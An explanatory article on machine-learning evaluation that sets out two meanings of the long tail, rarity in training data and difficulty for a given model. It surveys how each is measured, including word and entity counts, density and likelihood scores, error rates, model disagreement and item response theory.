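# Rare and hard inputs as two definitions of the long tail in model evaluation

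## What are the two definitions of a long-tail case?

In machine learning, some researchers use "long-tail case" to mean an input that is rare in a model's training data, while others use it to mean an input that a particular model gets wrong unusually often. A photograph of a ziggurat is a long-tail case in the first sense because few photographs show one. But a model that has learned what stepped pyramids look like may recognise it every time, so it may not be a long-tail case for that model in the second sense. People who test models care about both kinds because a model can have a good average score and still fail badly on either.

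A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples well. The training distribution is the mix of inputs from which those examples come, including the proportion of each kind. If 30% of the photographs in a training set show dogs and one in 100,000 shows a pangolin, the model has 30,000 times as many photographs of dogs to learn from as of pangolins. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs the model receives once people use it, and it may be quite different. Engineers usually evaluate a model by counting its errors on a test set, a collection of examples they kept out of training.

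### Where the term comes from

In a long text, the second most frequent word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on down to a large number of words that hardly appear at all. George Kingsley Zipf plotted this relationship between rank and frequency in the 1920s. According to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, Jean-Baptiste Estoup, an official of the French institute of stenography, was perhaps the first to notice it. Statisticians call this kind of curve a power law.

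The phrase "long tail" became popular through Anderson's *The Long Tail*, an October 2004 article in Wired about online shops, which have no shelf space to pay for. *The Long Tail* reported that an average Barnes & Noble bookshop carried 130,000 titles, yet more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000. Each of those titles sold few copies. This tail is defined only by sales counts, and the books in it are no harder to ship than bestsellers.

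Machine learning researchers first applied the long-tail curve to classes, the categories into which a model sorts its inputs. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, observed that people and windows are far more common in scenes than coffins and ziggurats, and fitted a power law to the object counts in a large image collection. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, in *LVIS*, a dataset of more than 1,000 object categories, attributed its many categories with few images to the same Zipf curve. The definition that grew out of such work requires only counting the training examples in each class. If class k has n_k of the n training examples, its label frequency is n_k/n. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, give an imbalance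 ratio of 500 for iNaturalist 2018, which has 437,513 training photographs of 8,142 species, an average of about 54 per species.

Class counts don't measure the variety within a class. Most people in photographs stand, as Zhu and colleagues noted, but a person can adopt many unusual poses. Similarly, most buses have a single body, but a few bend in the middle. Text also varies within a class. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film review that uses several phrases of praise, such as "tremendous promise", before calling the film inept. Such reviews are rare, even though negative reviews are common.

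Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this observation into a theory. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of inputs that share features. Bird photographs, for instance, divide by species, perspective and setting (close up, in foliage, against the sky), and some of these groups are much more frequent than others. In his theory, a distribution is long-tailed when a few subpopulations are frequent and many are rare. The groups depend on the features the learning algorithm uses, so they need not be labelled or match any category a person would name.

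Feldman bases his argument on subpopulations that appear exactly once in a training set of n examples. He calls such a group atypical if it makes up roughly 1/n of all data, and an outlier if it is far rarer. A model memorises an example's label if it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set. Memorising the label will probably improve the model's performance on every later input from the group if the group is atypical, but will gain almost nothing if it is an outlier. It is impossible to tell from a single example which kind of group it came from, so an algorithm that does not memorise outliers will also miss atypical groups.

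A model's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ for each training example that is the only one from its subpopulation and that the model fails to fit. Here τ₁ is in effect the average true frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in the training data. For 50,000 subpopulations with Zipf-distributed frequencies and n = 50,000 training examples, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples in that setting are the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points above the optimum.

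Rarity and difficulty are closely linked in this theory, but the link depends on an assumption. The result matters for tasks in which, for a large share of the subpopulations, the algorithm cannot work out the right label until it has seen an example. If the label of a rare group can be inferred from the rest of the data, the group can be rare without adding to the model's error.

### The tail as a set of failures

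Researchers in trajectory prediction defined the long tail differently, partly because they had no classes to count. Their programs estimate where cars and pedestrians will be a few seconds from now and output a series of coordinates. Lian, Zhang and Li (2025) explain in *CDKFormer* that continuous outputs have no sharp boundaries between classes, so earlier work identified tail samples by a difficulty score.

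An early example is *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021). Average errors in the field looked promising, but most of the data consisted of simple scenes in which a path continues smoothly. To show the exceptions, the paper used ETH-UCY, a dataset of crowded pedestrian scenes. It plotted the samples by the error of a Kalman filter, a classical method that extrapolates from past motion. The tail of this plot is the samples with very large errors, whereas Zipf and Anderson ranked things by how often they occur. There are few such samples, but the situations in them are not necessarily unusual.

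Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, defined the tail using the errors of the model they were training instead of a Kalman filter. A scene belongs to the tail if the model's error on any road user in it exceeds a threshold. They repeat the check during training, so a scene leaves the tail once the model has learned to predict it. They rejected a rarity-based alternative, clustering the scenes and treating small clusters as the tail, because a small cluster does not always mean a high error.

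Lian and colleagues combine both definitions in a single tail score. They multiply each sample's difficulty and rarity scores and take the square root, because they consider the two properties "not identical" but closely related. The two original scores can't be recovered from the combined one. If both run from 0 to 1, a sample with rarity 0.9 and difficulty 0.1 gets a tail score of 0.3, and so does a sample with rarity 0.1 and difficulty 0.9.

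In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge in the literature they surveyed. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for a fact to count as long-tail knowledge.

### Both definitions in one formula

A compact notation holds both ideas. It comes from Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning*, who apply both measures to robots that find their way through city streets. Let z stand for a pattern, a group to which inputs belong, and let p(z) be the share of the data that falls under it. **Rarity** is low p(z). For difficulty, take a model f and work out its expected error on that pattern alone, which statisticians call its conditional risk:

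r_f(z) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) | Z = z ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, f(x) is the model's output and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, r_f(z) is simply the error rate on the pattern. **Difficulty** is high r_f(z), and a hard input is one on which the model errs much more than it does on average. That average is the sum of the conditional risks over all patterns, each weighted by how common the pattern is:

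R(f) = Σ p(z) · r_f(z)

The share p(z) is a property of the data, so it stays the same whichever model an engineer uses. The risk r_f(z) depends on both the model and its training data, so it changes if the engineer switches models or trains the same design on a different mix of data. Calling an input hard therefore requires specifying a model, while calling it rare only requires a clear distribution.

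Both quantities also depend on how finely someone divides the inputs into patterns. If every photograph counts as its own pattern, all of them are equally rare and the notion of rarity is useless. If the pattern is "any handwritten 3", unusual 3s are grouped with ordinary ones and no longer count as rare.

Suppose a machine reads handwritten digits, and 0.1% of its inputs are 3s with a flat top, which look rather like 7s. If it misreads half of them, they add 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.05 percentage points, to the average risk. Suppose also that ordinary 4s and 9s make up 20% of inputs and that the machine misreads 5% of them. They add 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percentage point, which is twenty times as much. In a test of 10,000 digits, the flat-topped 3s would account for about 5 errors and the 4s and 9s for about 100.

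An engineer who wants a better average will work on the 4s and 9s and could ignore the flat-topped 3s indefinitely, because even a perfect fix would reduce error by only 0.05 points. But a person who always writes 3s that way would still have half of them misread. Rare patterns can also affect the average substantially when there are many of them, just as Amazon's obscure titles together outsold its hits. A hundred patterns, each as frequent and as often misread as the flat-topped 3, would cover 10% of inputs and add 5 points of error.

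An input can be rare or common, and hard or easy, which gives four combinations. The table shows illustrative examples of each for a program that forecasts the movements of road users. The entries in the right-hand column could change with a better program.

| | Easy for the model | Hard for the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | A car keeps to its lane on a clear road | A pedestrian stands at the kerb of a busy crossing and may or may not step out |
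| **Rare** | A steamroller creeps straight ahead along an empty street | A driver swings into a sudden U-turn |

Two evaluators can both truthfully say they tested the long tail even if the U-turn is the only case they share. The one who selects cases by rarity will also include the steamroller, and the one who selects them by error will also include the pedestrian.

### Rare in training and rare in use

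The share p(z) depends on which distribution is used, and at least two matter for a model, including those of its training data and its deployment inputs. A pattern can be rare in training and common in deployment. For example, Badhe and colleagues use the name "New Tail" for events and facts that emerge after the cutoff date of a language model's training data. An election held the week after the cutoff does not appear in that data, but a month later it may be among the things people ask about most. The reverse can also happen, as when a model trained on many images of dogs is used with a camera in a bottling plant, where dogs hardly ever appear.

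The training distribution shapes the model and therefore r_f(z), the error on each pattern. The deployment distribution supplies the weights p(z) used to average those errors into the error that users experience. Unless otherwise specified, "rare" means rare in training, because a lack of training examples can affect what the model learns.

A test set has a third mix of classes, which may match neither of the other two. Researchers who study rare classes often balance their test sets so that every class counts equally. Zhang and colleagues list 24,426 test images for iNaturalist 2018, which works out at three per species, although the best-covered species has 500 times as many training images as the worst-covered. The resulting average is a fair summary across species, but it differs from the error rate a naturalist would find on a walk, because they would see common birds more often than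 rare ones.

### Reducible and irreducible error

A high r_f(z) can come from reducible or irreducible error. More data or a better model would remove reducible error, which is called epistemic when it comes from a lack of data. Irreducible error, usually called aleatoric, remains for any model because the input does not determine the answer or the label is wrong.

A model's total error can include both irreducible error and error that better training could remove. Suppose that 70% of pedestrians who stand at the kerb in a certain posture wait and 30% step out, and that nothing in the recording distinguishes the two groups. The best possible forecast is always "waits", which is wrong in 30% of cases. If a model is wrong in 45% of cases, 30 percentage points of its error are irreducible and better training could remove the other 15. This 30% minimum applies only to the given input, and a sharper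 camera that showed where the pedestrians were looking might lower it.

Wrong labels create a different kind of error floor. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides the tail into rare classes, atypical samples within a class, and noise. Its example of an atypical sample is a lobster against a cluttered background, and its example of noise is a crab labelled as a lobster. Both look like hard cases in practice. Better features or more varied training images would help with the lobster, but the crab can only be fixed by correcting the label or removing the image. Feldman argues that the main obstacle to an accurate model is too little data on rare and atypical instances, rather than label noise.

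Some authors define "rare" and "hard" by this distinction. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the driverless-car company Waymo, uses "rare" for cases with reducible error, which more data could lower, and "hard" for cases with irreducible error. A detector that fails on a pedestrian in a Halloween costume has had few costumes to learn from, and more examples should help. A distant car almost wholly hidden behind another returns too few laser points to identify it, so more examples like it would not resolve the ambiguity. This meaning of "hard" is narrower than high r_f(z), which also covers errors caused by too little data or by a model too weak for the task.

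## How is the rarity of an input measured?

The simplest way to measure rarity is to count. For a photograph, an engineer can count the training images that share its class label. Text usually has no class labels, so researchers count how often things like its words, names and facts appear in the training data. When an input has no obvious parts to count, they can fit a statistical model to the training data and use it to estimate the input's probability. Language models already compute such probabilities for text. These methods can rank the same inputs quite differently.

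### Counting words

Some words are millions of times more common than others, so researchers usually put word frequencies on a logarithmic scale. The Zipf scale uses the number of times a word w occurs per billion words of text:

Zipf(w) = log₁₀(occurrences of w per billion words)

*Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022) treats an English word as rare if it occurs at most once per million words, which is a Zipf score of 3 or less. A word that occurs once per thousand words has a Zipf score of 6.

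Word frequencies can be combined in different ways to score a whole prompt. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, a study of language models that judge whether requests are safe, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt the Zipf score of its rarest word. *Adam's Law* (2026) estimates a sentence's frequency by multiplying the frequencies of its words. This product ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score, although the first event is far more common.

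Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) prefer to count whole words, because token counts reflect both real differences between texts and where a tokenizer happens to split them.

### Counting entities and facts

Many questions people ask a language model are about a particular person, place or organisation, which researchers call an entity. Counting mentions of an entity is harder than counting occurrences of a word. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the animal and the American football team, and it misses passages that call the team "the Bills" or "the team".

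*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often entities appear in a model's training data by labelling the entire corpus. The researchers used English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens, and tagged each mention of more than 7 million entities with the entity's unique identifier. Some identifiers came from Wikipedia editors' hyperlinks. For other names, a program chose the entity whose description best fitted the context, and another program worked out what phrases such as "the team" referred to. The researchers then split the labelled articles into 10.5 million chunks and trained 12 models on these alone. They can trace each chunk to the training step that used it, so they can count how often an entity has appeared in a model's training data up to any point.

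To check the labels, they retrieved chunks for 1,000 entities and had a language model judge whether each chunk mentioned the right one. At least 97% of the chunks found through the identifiers were correct, however many they retrieved. Precision was 84% for a search on the entity's exact name, and 27% for a search that also accepted its aliases and ignored capitalization. Here, adding aliases mostly added mentions of other things, though it is a common way to catch more mentions.

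A corpus can mention two entities often without stating the fact that links them. Gottesman and colleagues therefore counted the chunks that mention both the subject of a question and the answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, this count tracked their model's accuracy better than the count for either entity alone or Wikipedia pageviews, the usual proxy for popularity. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) more narrowly requires both entities to appear in the same sentence.

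Neither count establishes that the text states the fact, since a sentence that mentions Paris and France may be about a rail strike. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) treats a question as unanswerable unless a search of the training data finds a document with the information needed to answer it. The search begins with documents that contain the question's keywords and the correct answer. If none of those is relevant, the search extends to passages with a similar meaning.

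Counts can also correlate with other properties of an entity. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often 215 countries and territories are mentioned in the training data of OLMo 2, one of the few language models with a public training corpus. A few countries, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less. Mentions correlate with land area (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a test that compares frequently mentioned countries with rarely mentioned ones also tends to compare large countries with small ones.

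### Searching trillions of tokens

LMEnt's corpus is about 0.09% the size of OLMo 2's. For larger corpora, researchers use an index like the one in *Infini-gram* (2024). It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. The *Infini-gram* indexes cover 5 trillion tokens. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

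Others have built on this method. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds passages in a model's training data that match its output word for word, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a more compact index to search recent web crawls.

An exact search misses documents that use only a synonym of the search term, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma". *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) used a language model to suggest synonyms and related terms for 301 test queries. This raised the share of relevant documents found from 69.6% to 85.0%, and from 16% to 45% for the worst-served tenth of queries. But the expanded searches matched about 3.8 million documents per query, of which only 228 on average were relevant, so the number of matches can't be used as a count of relevant documents. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that accepts similar wordings directly, and 95% of its searches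 of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus take under 0.3 seconds.

A count of zero is especially hard to interpret, because the entity may be absent from the corpus or the program that links names to entities may have failed to recognise it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes these cases from its frequency analysis for this reason, and because zero has no logarithm. The exclusion is reasonable, but it may also remove the rarest entities from the analysis.

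### When the training data are secret

Most companies do not publish the training data for their commercial models. An evaluator can still count words in a public corpus and assume that the training data is similar. *Adam's Law* takes this position and suggests that any text corpus will work.

The results of Kim and colleagues are a reason to choose the corpus more carefully. They trained models from scratch on four public collections of web text and compared the word frequencies in each collection, P, with those in various benchmarks, Q. Their measure is the unigram cross-entropy:

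UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

The cross-entropy between a benchmark and a corpus is low when the words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. All four corpora contained nearly all of the benchmarks' vocabulary, but in different proportions. For the largest models, trained on three of the corpora, cross-entropy correctly predicted which corpus would give the highest accuracy and which the lowest on each of eight benchmarks. No corpus was the best match for every benchmark. FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, was closest to the science questions, while C4 was closer to two benchmarks about everyday situations. A word's rarity in one web corpus can therefore be a misleading measure of its rarity for a model trained on another.

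For entities, the usual substitute for counting mentions in training data is popularity, especially Wikipedia pageviews. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares pageviews with mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data for OLMo 3. For 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.76. Among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, it averaged only 0.10.

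Some of this drop comes from how the entities were chosen. The sample included only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned of each type, and leaving out the middle makes the overall correlation look stronger. Correlations also tend to weaken within any narrow range. But for the least-mentioned people and places, the correlation was practically zero (0.003 and −0.022). Pageviews can separate famous people from obscure ones, but they can't rank obscure people by how often they appear in a model's training data.

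Mozafari and colleagues got a somewhat better estimate of how often entities are mentioned by repeatedly asking OLMo which of two entities was more popular. Among the least-mentioned entities, the resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.3 with the number of mentions. An evaluator who uses this ranking relies on the model under test to define which entities are rare for it.

Popularity also has more than one meaning. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures an entity's popularity by how many of 432,562 verified facts point to it. A country may count as popular by this measure because it is the answer to thousands of these facts, even if few people look up its page.

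Word counts also miss new meanings of old words. Alloula and colleagues estimated word frequencies from samples of the public FineWeb corpora and used them to score prompts with slang and events from after July 2024. One prompt contained "learn Chinese", which sports fans had begun directing at underperforming players to imply that they might soon have to play in China. The prompt's words are common and it scored 4.87, but the slang meaning was probably too new to be in the models' training data. None of the models changed its verdict on the prompt after reading an explanation of the phrase, perhaps because the familiar meaning also made sense there.

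### Estimating a density

Researchers can score the rarity of an image or sensor reading by fitting a model p(x) to the training data and computing −log p(x). For continuous inputs, p(x) is a probability density, which is the probability per unit of volume near x. The space has one dimension for each number in the input, so a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in 3,072 dimensions.

This score often contradicts common sense. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of density model on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs of animals and vehicles. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), such reversals are particularly likely when the new images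 are simpler than the training images.

Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, found the same pattern with handwritten digits. The digits with the highest density were all 1s, even after the researchers removed every 1 from the training data. Handwritten 1s look very much alike, so they occupy a small volume of pixel space and their density there is high, although they are no more frequent than other digits. Krusinga and colleagues argue that the densities are often accurate but don't mean what people expect, while some other researchers attribute such results to inaccurate models.

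Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem would remain even if the density model had no errors at all. Their argument rests on the change-of-variables formula. Let f be a function that describes each input in a different but equivalent way, so that x can always be recovered from f(x). If p_X is the density of the original descriptions and p_Z the density of the new ones, then:

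p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) · |det ∂f/∂x|⁻¹

The determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes space near x. The more f stretches space, the lower the density.

Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides between 1 and 3 cm, and every length in that range is equally likely. The density of the side length is 0.5 everywhere, so no tile is rarer than another. If the factory records areas instead, then f(x) = x² and the stretching factor is 2x. The density is now 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the smallest tile and 0.5/6 ≈ 0.083 for the largest, which makes the largest tile three times "rarer" than the smallest even though the tiles are the same.

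Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, for almost any set of scores there is an equivalent description of the inputs in which their densities equal those scores. This description can be constructed by stretching a single coordinate, at each point, by the ratio of the old density to the desired score. Ranking inputs by density is therefore meaningful only if the choice of representation is justified.

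In one example image, almost all pixels are shades of black and about one in 1,000 is white. The blacks cover a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than the whites do, so both have a density of about 0.001. One pixel in 10,000 is a particular dark grey with a density of 0.0001. A density threshold can therefore flag the grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, while classifying the white ones as normal.

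The total probability of a region avoids this problem, because the same inputs fall inside the region however they are described. For example, white pixels make up 0.1% of the image in any colour system. This total is the share p(z) from the previous section, and using it requires someone to decide where each group begins and ends. The evaluator can also divide p(x) by a second density that represents unusual inputs. The stretching factors then cancel, but the evaluator has to guess in advance what unusual inputs look like.

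Many researchers instead estimate density over learned features, the internal numbers with which a neural network summarises an input. Moving a digit two pixels to the left changes many pixel values but hardly changes a good summary. When Krusinga and colleagues estimated densities over such a summary, the images rated typical and unusual matched their intuition. Jiang and colleagues' rarity score for driving scenes also uses a density model. Feature densities are more useful than pixel densities, but Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to them too. The scores also depend on the network that supplies the features. If that is the network under test, an input it represents poorly may score as more or less rare than it is.

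### Likelihood under a language model

A language model gives a probability q to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of a whole text, and its negative logarithm is a convenient rarity score:

−log q(x) = −Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Godbole and Jia used this score to build test sets called Likelihood Splits. They scored every example in a dataset with GPT-2, an early language model, put the least likely examples in the test set and trained other models on the rest. In one version, they only gave GPT-2 a prompt describing the task. In the main version, they first fine-tuned it on the dataset, which they divided into three parts so that GPT-2 never scored text it had been fine-tuned on.

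They applied the method to three datasets. In Spider, a model translates questions into database queries. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In BoolQ, it answers yes/no questions about short passages. The table compares the main version with random test sets. Its last column covers a version in which the unlikely examples are no longer than the others.

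| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, random test set | Accuracy, unlikely test set | Relative rise in error | Rise with length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 59% | 34% |
| SNLI | ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 93% | 104% |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% | 33% | 35% |

Measuring rarity by likelihood requires controlling for length, because every additional word lowers the likelihood. A 10-word sentence whose words each have a probability of 1/50 has a likelihood of about 10⁻¹⁷. A 30-word sentence with more predictable words, at 1/20 each, has a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁹, so it looks far rarer. Godbole and Jia grouped the examples by length and took the least likely from each group. They also considered perplexity, which is based on the average log-likelihood per word, but it put too many short examples in the test set. Length explains a good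 part of the extra error on Spider but none of it on the other two datasets.

Godbole and Jia conclude that these test sets are difficult because their examples are rare. Their evidence is a reversed split, in which models were trained on the unlikely examples and tested on the likely ones. ELECTRA-large scored 96.7% on the reversed SNLI split, better than on a random test set. But this would also happen if likely sentences were easier regardless of the training data.

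Their other results suggest a mixture of causes. In the version with a prompt, 25% of the unlikely Spider questions needed an "extra hard" database query, compared with 16% of random ones. Harder queries alone would have lowered T5-base's accuracy from 80.6% to about 77%, but it fell to 64.8%. On SNLI, human accuracy also dropped, from 88.7% to 83.6%, so some of the unlikely examples are probably ambiguous or mislabelled, and a better model would not remove the errors they cause.

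Odd phrasing or spelling also makes a text unlikely, even when its meaning is common. "Wher is teh station?" is an improbable string of letters, but travellers often ask where the station is. Paraphrases with the same meaning can differ in frequency, and *Adam's Law* chooses the most frequent of several as the prompt for a model.

### How rarity turns into loss

The score −log q(x) is also the language model's loss on the text, the quantity that training reduces. If an evaluator also uses this loss to measure difficulty, a text's rarity and its difficulty for that model are the same number. A graph of one against the other will be a straight line for any model and any texts, so it can't show whether rare texts are hard.

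If p(x) is the text's true probability in the training distribution, the score splits into two parts:

−log q(x) = −log p(x) + log[p(x)/q(x)]

A text's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. This is the sum of the text's rarity and the amount by which the model underestimates its probability. Suppose a text has a true probability of one in a billion, but the model puts it at one in a trillion. In base-10 logarithms, its score is 9 + 3 = 12. A text with a true probability of one in a trillion, which the model judges correctly, scores 12 + 0 = 12. Nobody knows the true probability of natural text, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone which case applies.

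The solution is to measure error on a separate task. Godbole and Jia scored rarity with GPT-2 but measured error by counting wrong database queries and wrong labels, mostly from other models. They also found that their test sets were not unfair to GPT-2 itself, since on Spider it trailed T5-base by about as much on unlikely examples (8.8 points) as on random ones (9.3 points). The choice of language model still matters somewhat, because when they replaced GPT-2 with a larger version, 16% of the examples in the main Spider test set changed.

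The way a test is marked can also make its scores depend on likelihood. Kim and colleagues point out that in a common form of multiple-choice testing, the program adds each possible answer to the question and selects the one with the lowest language-model loss. It can therefore select a wrong answer in familiar words over a correct one in unusual words. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having the model write its own answer and checking whether it is right.

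### Rare in which unit?

An input can be rare at one level and common at another. The question "Who was mayor of the town in 1953?" contains only ordinary words, but if the town is small, the mayor's name may appear in only one document. A question can also refer to a common entity by a rare name, such as "the Nickel City" for Buffalo, New York. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* therefore keeps separate counts for an entity under all its names and for the particular name in the question.

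Combinations quickly become rare as they get longer. The 5-trillion-token corpus used in *Infini-gram* contains at least 2 quadrillion distinct token sequences, and most long sequences occur only once. Shorter or more abstract combinations are more informative. For instance, Xia and colleagues score the features of a navigation scene jointly. Badhe and colleagues give the example of sentences that mix two languages. Models often handle these sentences badly even if they handle each language well, because the mixture is rarer than either language.

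Tasks can be rare too. Recipes and contracts are both common, but few people ask for a recipe in the form of a contract. A text index cannot count such requests, because the same task can be worded in many ways. To estimate how rare a task is, someone would have to label a sample of the training data by task.

Rarity depends on the corpus as much as on the unit. Badhe and colleagues note that a fact that is rare on the web may be basic knowledge in contract law or materials science. If a hospital measured rarity against general web text, much of its everyday vocabulary might count as rare.

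## How is an input's difficulty for a given model measured?

The simplest way to measure difficulty is to give a model some inputs and count how often it is wrong. This gives r_f(z), the model's error on a pattern, but it requires knowing the right answers, and the result of a single attempt at each input depends heavily on chance. Other methods use the model's confidence, its behaviour during training or the answers of other models. These methods don't all measure the same thing, so an input can look hard by one and easy by another.

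### Error, loss and repeated runs

A classifier's loss on an input is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right label. Loss distinguishes narrow successes from comfortable ones, which counting errors can't do. If a classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.51 for one photograph and 0.99 for another, it labels both correctly, but its loss is 0.67 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Loss also penalises overconfidence. The loss on a wrong answer is 0.92 if the model gave the right label a probability of 0.4, and 6.9 if that probability was 0.001. Two models with the same number of errors can therefore have very different losses.

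Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in another. The pass rate is the share of runs that give the right answer, and one minus the pass rate estimates the model's expected error on that question. If the expected error is p, an estimate from k runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/k). For a question the model fails half the time, that is about 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 points with 100.

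At 100 runs each, a test of 1,000 questions needs 100,000 answers. Measuring the difficulty of a group takes far fewer. One run on each of 100 similar questions also gives a standard error of about 5 points or less for the group, though it gives little information about any one question. Repeated runs with the same wording also miss the variation that wording causes. A model may always fail a question in one wording and always pass it in another.

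### Disagreement, training history and effort

Without the right answers, an evaluator can still check whether several models agree. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, trained N models of different sizes on different subsets of the data and averaged the disagreement over all pairs:

disagreement(x) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ JS(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x))

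JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. Disagreement mostly measures reducible error, since models trained on too few examples of something tend to make different predictions about it. It can miss irreducible error. If every model gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 70% chance of waiting, their disagreement is zero, but the best forecast is still wrong 30% of the time. Disagreement is also low when all the models make the same mistake, such as classifying a flat-topped 3 as a 7.

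Another approach is to follow an example through training, in which a model usually goes over the same data many times. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, describe several scores of this kind. A forgetting score counts how often the model gets an example right on one pass and wrong on the next. Others use P_t, the probability the model gives the example's label after pass t. Over T passes with a mean of P̄, two methods called Data Maps and Data-IQ calculate:

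Data Maps: (1/T) Σ (P_t − P̄)²

Data-IQ: (1/T) Σ P_t(1 − P_t)

Let P_t be the probability a model gives the correct label after training pass t. The Data Maps score is high when P_t varies widely between passes, and the Data-IQ score is high when P_t stays near 0.5. Suppose P_t is 0.5 after every pass for one photograph and alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 for another. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the first photograph scores 0 on Data Maps and 0.25 on Data-IQ, while the second scores 0.16 and 0.09. Data Maps treats its score as epistemic uncertainty and Data-IQ treats its score as aleatoric uncertainty, although the probabilities alone can't establish whether more data would help.

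Training histories exist only for examples in the training set, so they measure how hard an example is to learn, which may differ from how hard it is for the finished model. Carlini and colleagues had to train a model on test images to apply one of their scores to those images. They also tried ranking examples by when a model learned them, but dropped the idea because different network designs gave different orders.

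Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The number of tokens they use is an easy measure of difficulty to collect, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. However, token count measures effort, which is only loosely related to error. Adding forty numbers takes many tokens even if the model never makes a mistake, while a trick question may get a short, confident and wrong reply.

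### Difficulty relative to ability

A weak model fails many questions that a strong one passes, so its errors alone don't reveal which questions are unusually hard for it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is:

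P_ij = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination a_j describes how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a_j is 1, the chance is 88% for a model two units above the question's difficulty and 12% for a model two units below it.

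A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives all questions the same discrimination. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses it to turn many language models' answers into a fine-grained difficulty score for each example. A third version, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies to multilingual tests, adds a minimum chance of success c_j for lucky guesses:

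P_ij = c_j + (1 − c_j) · σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

To fit any of these, researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. A program then searches for the model abilities and question parameters that best explain the table. It has to estimate them together, because a question is difficult if able models fail it, and a model is able if it answers difficult questions correctly.

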